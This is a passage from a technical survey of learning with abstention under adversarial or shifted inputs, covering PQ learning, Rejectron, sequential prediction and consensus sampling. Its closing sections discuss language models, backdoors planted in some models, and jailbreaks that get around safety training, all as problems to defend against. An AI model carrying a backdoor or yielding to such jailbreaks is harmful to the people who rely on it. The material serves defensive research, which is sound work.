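There seems to be no published test of either 2026 bagging method on neural networks. The closest entry in the RobustBench table is a 2020 ensemble of three networks, which reached 51.56%. A single network of the same architecture reached 49.25%, but the two came from different projects with different training methods, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of voting. Bagging has a handicap in practice because each network in Montasser's version would train on average on only about 40% of the distinct training images, and adversarial training benefits a great deal from more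 data. A fair test would give the same total computing time to a bagged vote and to one large network trained on all the data.

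## Declining to answer when inputs can be anything

The guarantees so far cover only alterations inside U(x), and some attackers don't stay inside any small set. Spammers who want explicit images to pass a filter often distort them conspicuously, because the images only have to fool the filter. Inputs can also change without an attacker. A classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the signs of COVID-19. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), which Montasser wrote with Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai and Yael Kalai, allows the test inputs to be anything at all.

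A learner that must always answer can have no accuracy guarantee in this setting. Unless its classifier is perfect, it gets some input wrong, and an attacker who finds that input can submit it repeatedly until almost every answer is wrong. Letting the learner abstain is not enough if it decides where to abstain before it sees any test inputs, because it will usually still answer some input wrongly, and the attacker can repeat that one. The learner therefore also needs a batch of test inputs, which can be unlabeled. A thousand near copies of one odd input may each look normal alone, but finding them all in one batch is suspicious.

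### PQ learning

In PQ learning, P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is any distribution of test inputs. One rule f from the model class H gives the correct labels for both. The learner gets n labeled examples from P and n unlabeled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to classify. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Pr over x from P [x is outside S] + Pr over x from Q [x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

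The first term measures abstentions on P, even though the learner must classify inputs from Q. No useful learner can guarantee few abstentions on Q, because Q may have nothing in common with P. But the abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. If 40% of the test inputs are hostile and the rest come from P, this distance is at most 40%. A learner that abstains on 1% of inputs from P then abstains on at most 41% of the test inputs.

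Intervals on a line show why the learner needs both abstention and the test batch. Suppose the training inputs 4, 5 and 6 are positive, while 1 and 9 are negative. The true interval must start between 1 and 4 and end between 6 and 9. A learner that abstains in those two gaps and answers everywhere else makes no mistakes, whatever the test inputs are. With enough training data, few new inputs from P fall into the gaps.

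If all the training inputs are negative, the true interval could lie between any two neighboring ones, and a learner that abstained in every gap would almost never answer. Instead, the learner uses the test batch to decide where to abstain. It abstains in any gap that contains more than k test inputs and answers "negative" everywhere else. The true interval contains no training inputs, so it lies inside a single gap, and the learner makes at most k mistakes on the batch.

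### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, does something similar for any class of finite VC dimension:

1. Run ERM on the labeled training data to get h.
2. Among the models in H that agree with h on every training input, find the model c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs that h would still classify.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain from now on wherever they disagree, and return to step 2.
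4. Otherwise, stop.

Step 2 takes a single ERM run on artificial data. The data contain n + 1 copies of each training input, labeled by h, and one copy of each remaining test input, given the opposite of h's label. Each round excludes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

Errors are rare because the true rule f is itself a candidate in step 2. If h still classified more than a share ε of the batch incorrectly, f would disagree with it on all of those inputs and the algorithm would continue. This holds whatever the attacker put in the batch.

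Rejectron rarely abstains on inputs from P because it never abstains on a training input. At most 1/ε + 1 models determine S, and a set that simple is unlikely to contain the whole training sample and still exclude much of P. S excludes at most about a d/(nε) share of P, up to logarithmic factors. A smaller ε means fewer errors but possibly more abstentions, and the two bounds are equal when ε is about √(d/n).

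With d = 10, δ = 5% and a million inputs of each kind, the theorem limits abstentions on P to 3.4% and errors on Q to 6.8%. These limits are much weaker than the rate of about d/n for ordinary learning, but for some classes no learner can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited unlabeled inputs from Q. Halving these limits therefore takes about four times as much data.

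A version of the guarantee also holds against an attacker who sees the training data, f, h and the algorithm before choosing the batch. If the attacker replaces only some of the inputs drawn from P, Rejectron abstains on few of the unaltered ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler relative of Rejectron. This version trains one classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstains on the inputs that look most like test inputs. The training data were 56,000 images of eight lowercase handwritten letters. In one test, half the inputs were capitals. In the other, an adversarial test, half were near copies of eight images, one per letter, that the letter classifier got wrong. With a suitable threshold, the method had a low error rate and abstained on few ordinary letters in both tests. SelectiveNet, a neural network that decides where to abstain without using test inputs, had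 an error rate of 0.81% in the first test and 76.78% in the second. The result supports the argument for using a test batch, but an attack that uses thousands of near copies of eight images is easy to notice.

### What the guarantee requires

The need for a test batch is hard to meet in a system that must respond immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a system could still run the algorithm daily and flag suspicious inputs in hindsight. The guarantee covers the batch and future inputs from the same Q, so it no longer holds if an attacker changes tactics after the developer collects the batch.

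The labeling rule f must also stay the same. If lawmakers change which images are illegal, the theorem no longer applies. The class H must also fit f well. If the best model in H errs on a share η of both the training and test examples, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on Q and its abstention rate on P are both below √(η/8). For η = 2%, that limit is 5%.

The theorem sets no fixed limit on how often the classifier abstains on hostile inputs, so an attacker may still be able to deny service. If every abstention goes to a human reviewer, the attacker can overwhelm the reviewers. The classifier would still answer most unaltered inputs. But an attacker who can alter other people's inputs, for example by defacing a road sign, can stop the classifier from answering those inputs.

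Abstentions can also fall unequally on groups of people. A learner allowed to abstain on 2% of P could abstain on every member of a group that makes up 2% of P. Goldwasser and colleagues warn about unequal abstention rates, and also that designers could rely on abstention instead of collecting representative data. They say, for example, that developers should not use PQ learning to classify people's gender from photographs.

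### Efficient algorithms

Rejectron needs ERM to find the model in H that best fits artificial data, even when no model in H fits it perfectly. This is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that a weaker tool, a reliable learner, is enough. A reliable learner keeps one kind of error close to zero on noisy data. If that kind is false positives, it makes about as few false negatives as the best model in the class with no false positives. They proved that an efficient reliable learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner, and vice versa.

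This equivalence suggests that PQ learning is hard even for conjunctions, which are rules such as "A and B and not C". An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would give an efficient ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or". Whether an efficient learner for DNF formulas exists is a long-standing open problem.

Testable distribution shift (TDS) learning is a cruder form of abstention. The learner either outputs a classifier with low error on Q or rejects the whole test set, and it must accept if Q is the same as P. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that TDS learning and PQ learning are computationally equivalent when P can be any distribution, so the cruder form is no easier computationally in that setting.

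The surprising direction is from TDS to PQ. Suppose a TDS learner usually accepts a batch of m inputs from P but often rejects a batch from Q. If one replaces the P inputs with Q inputs one at a time, the chance of acceptance falls over m steps, so at least one step accounts for 1/m or more of the fall. That step gives a test that can tell, slightly better than chance, whether a single input came from P or Q. Klivans and colleagues combine many such tests to divide the input space into regions:

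- Where the TDS learner accepts, they use its classifier.
- Where nearly all inputs come from Q, they abstain.
- Where nearly all inputs come from P, any answer will do, because few test inputs land there.

A developer with a TDS learner that works for every P could therefore turn it into one that abstains input by input, with only a polynomial increase in running time. But the hardness results also carry over, so an efficient TDS learner for linear classifiers that worked for every P would solve the open problem about DNF formulas.

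Assumptions about P can avoid this obstacle. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first PQ algorithms whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features, for cases such as linear classifiers with Gaussian training inputs. The algorithms repeatedly cut out regions where test inputs are far more common than they would be under P. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) reduced the running time for DNF formulas of size s on uniformly random bits, so that its exponent grows as log² s instead of roughly √s.

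Another approach is to let the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. Klivans and colleagues' algorithm uses such requests to learn linear classifiers efficiently for any P and Q. Photographs and text are neither Gaussian nor random bits, and the models that process them are rarely linear, so a developer would probably have to rely on heuristics like the one in the letter experiments.

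### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Systems that can't wait for a batch need a sequential version of the theory. In each round, the learner receives either a clean input drawn from a fixed distribution or one chosen by an attacker, without being told which. It answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. Every mistake counts against it, but abstentions count only on clean inputs. Seeing the labels makes it much harder for an attacker to benefit from repeating an input.

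Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give an algorithm for the case where the learner knows the clean distribution. It keeps the set V of models that it has not yet ruled out and measures the remaining uncertainty as

Θ(V) = sum over k from 0 to d of β^k × ρ_k(V).

Here ρ_k(V) is the probability that V can label k random clean inputs in every possible way, and β is a number the developer chooses. For each new input, the algorithm computes what Θ would become under each of the two possible labels. If both values are above 3/4 of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.

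After a mistake, the correct label is the one with the smaller value, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never drops below 1, the algorithm makes at most d × log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes. It abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β. With d = 10, a million rounds and β = 1,000,000, it makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on at most two clean inputs on average. The bounds hold however many inputs the attacker injects, even if the attacker reacts to the learner's answers.

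Few developers know the clean distribution exactly. Without it, the learner has only a history that the attacker has contaminated, and estimates from that history can be misleading. If the attacker fixes all the injected inputs in advance, Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm keeps the expected total of mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs on the order of √(dT) over T rounds, and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For d = 10 and a million rounds, √(dT) is about 3,160. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first algorithm to cover every class of finite VC dimension, but its total grew as T^(3/4), which is about 31,600 for a million rounds, before other factors.

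A learner can also reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other, keeping mistakes to the order of T^α and clean abstentions to the order of dT^(1−α), for any α from 0 up to 1. Similar bounds hold if it sees the correct label only after answering. Blanchard and colleagues have comparable bounds for attackers who react to the learner, as real ones often do, but only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

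### Agents that may stop

An agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, so one mistake can lead to others. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to an agent that imitates an expert and may stop partway through a task. The agent learns from recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment. For a new environment, it has recordings of the situations but not the actions, such as dashcam footage from another city without the steering commands.

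The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions, along with a small set of other policies that also match them. The agent follows the first policy until any of the others would act differently, then stops.

With n recordings from each environment and N possible deterministic policies, the guarantee limits two quantities to about √(log N / n). The first is the chance that the agent stops in the training environment. The second is the agent's extra cost compared with the expert in the new environment before the agent stops, as a fraction of the highest possible cost. Running Rejectron separately at every step would multiply the number of recordings needed by the square of the number of steps, which is 10,000 for a 100-step task.

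Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example in fast traffic. The basic guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the stop. In a second version, the expert takes over and the guarantee bounds the total loss over the whole task. Both versions compare the agent to the expert, so an agent that imitates a bad expert can meet either guarantee and still behave badly.

### Language models

Applying these results to language models would require assumptions beyond those in the theorems. An attacker can rewrite a harmful prompt completely, so no small perturbation set around the original prompt covers everything the attacker could try. PQ learning avoids this problem but still needs a fixed rule for what is correct. A prompt can have many acceptable responses, and whether a response is harmful may depend on who is asking and why.

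The theory fits a prompt filter better than it fits the language model itself, because a filter that sorts prompts into allowed and disallowed under a written policy is a binary classifier. Recent prompts can serve as the unlabeled batch, and doubtful ones can go to a reviewer. The guarantee would still require a policy that doesn't change and a model class containing a model that applies the policy almost perfectly.

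A language model's refusal also differs from abstention in PQ learning. When a model refuses, it has in effect classified the request as one it should not fulfill, and it may be confidently wrong. Rejectron abstains when another model that fits the training data equally well would give a different answer. A high refusal rate on known harmful prompts therefore doesn't show that a model can recognize inputs for which its training data doesn't reliably determine the right answer.

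Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use abstention differently, for models that generate text or images. They combine k models, assuming that at least s are safe but not knowing which ones. Their method draws a response from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each of the k models gives to that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R failed attempts, it abstains. If only an unsafe model is likely to produce a response, the s lowest probabilities are small, so the method rarely accepts that response.

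For any set of harmful responses, the chance that the method outputs one is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. How often the method abstains depends on the safe models' overlap, which is how much probability they place on the same responses. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, or about 0.5% for R = 50. If each safe model produces a harmful response once in a million responses, the method with R = 50 does so at most once in 20,000.

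This method resembles bagging, where few models are wrong at the same place. That is a theorem for bagging, but here the safety of s models is an assumption. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than k − s models, while some jailbreaks work on many models at once. Even two harmless language models may also overlap so little in the probability they assign to long responses that the method would almost always abstain.

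Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from three sources, one of which hid a card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The unsafe source was also deliberately simple.

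Handling hostile inputs is a separate problem from making a system pursue the right goal. The theorems on classifiers and imitation take the correct labels or the expert's behavior as given and limit how far the learner departs from them. If the labels reflect the wrong goal, a learner can satisfy every guarantee and still reliably do the wrong thing. Rejectron could help in one narrow case, where the training data fit both the intended rule and an unintended one. It would then abstain on most of the test inputs where the two rules disagree, if the intended rule is in H and such inputs make up more than a small share of the batch.

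Consensus sampling comes closer to addressing the problem, because its safety bound holds whatever goals the unsafe models have. But it doesn't make any model safe, and if all k models share the same wrong goal, their agreement offers no protection.
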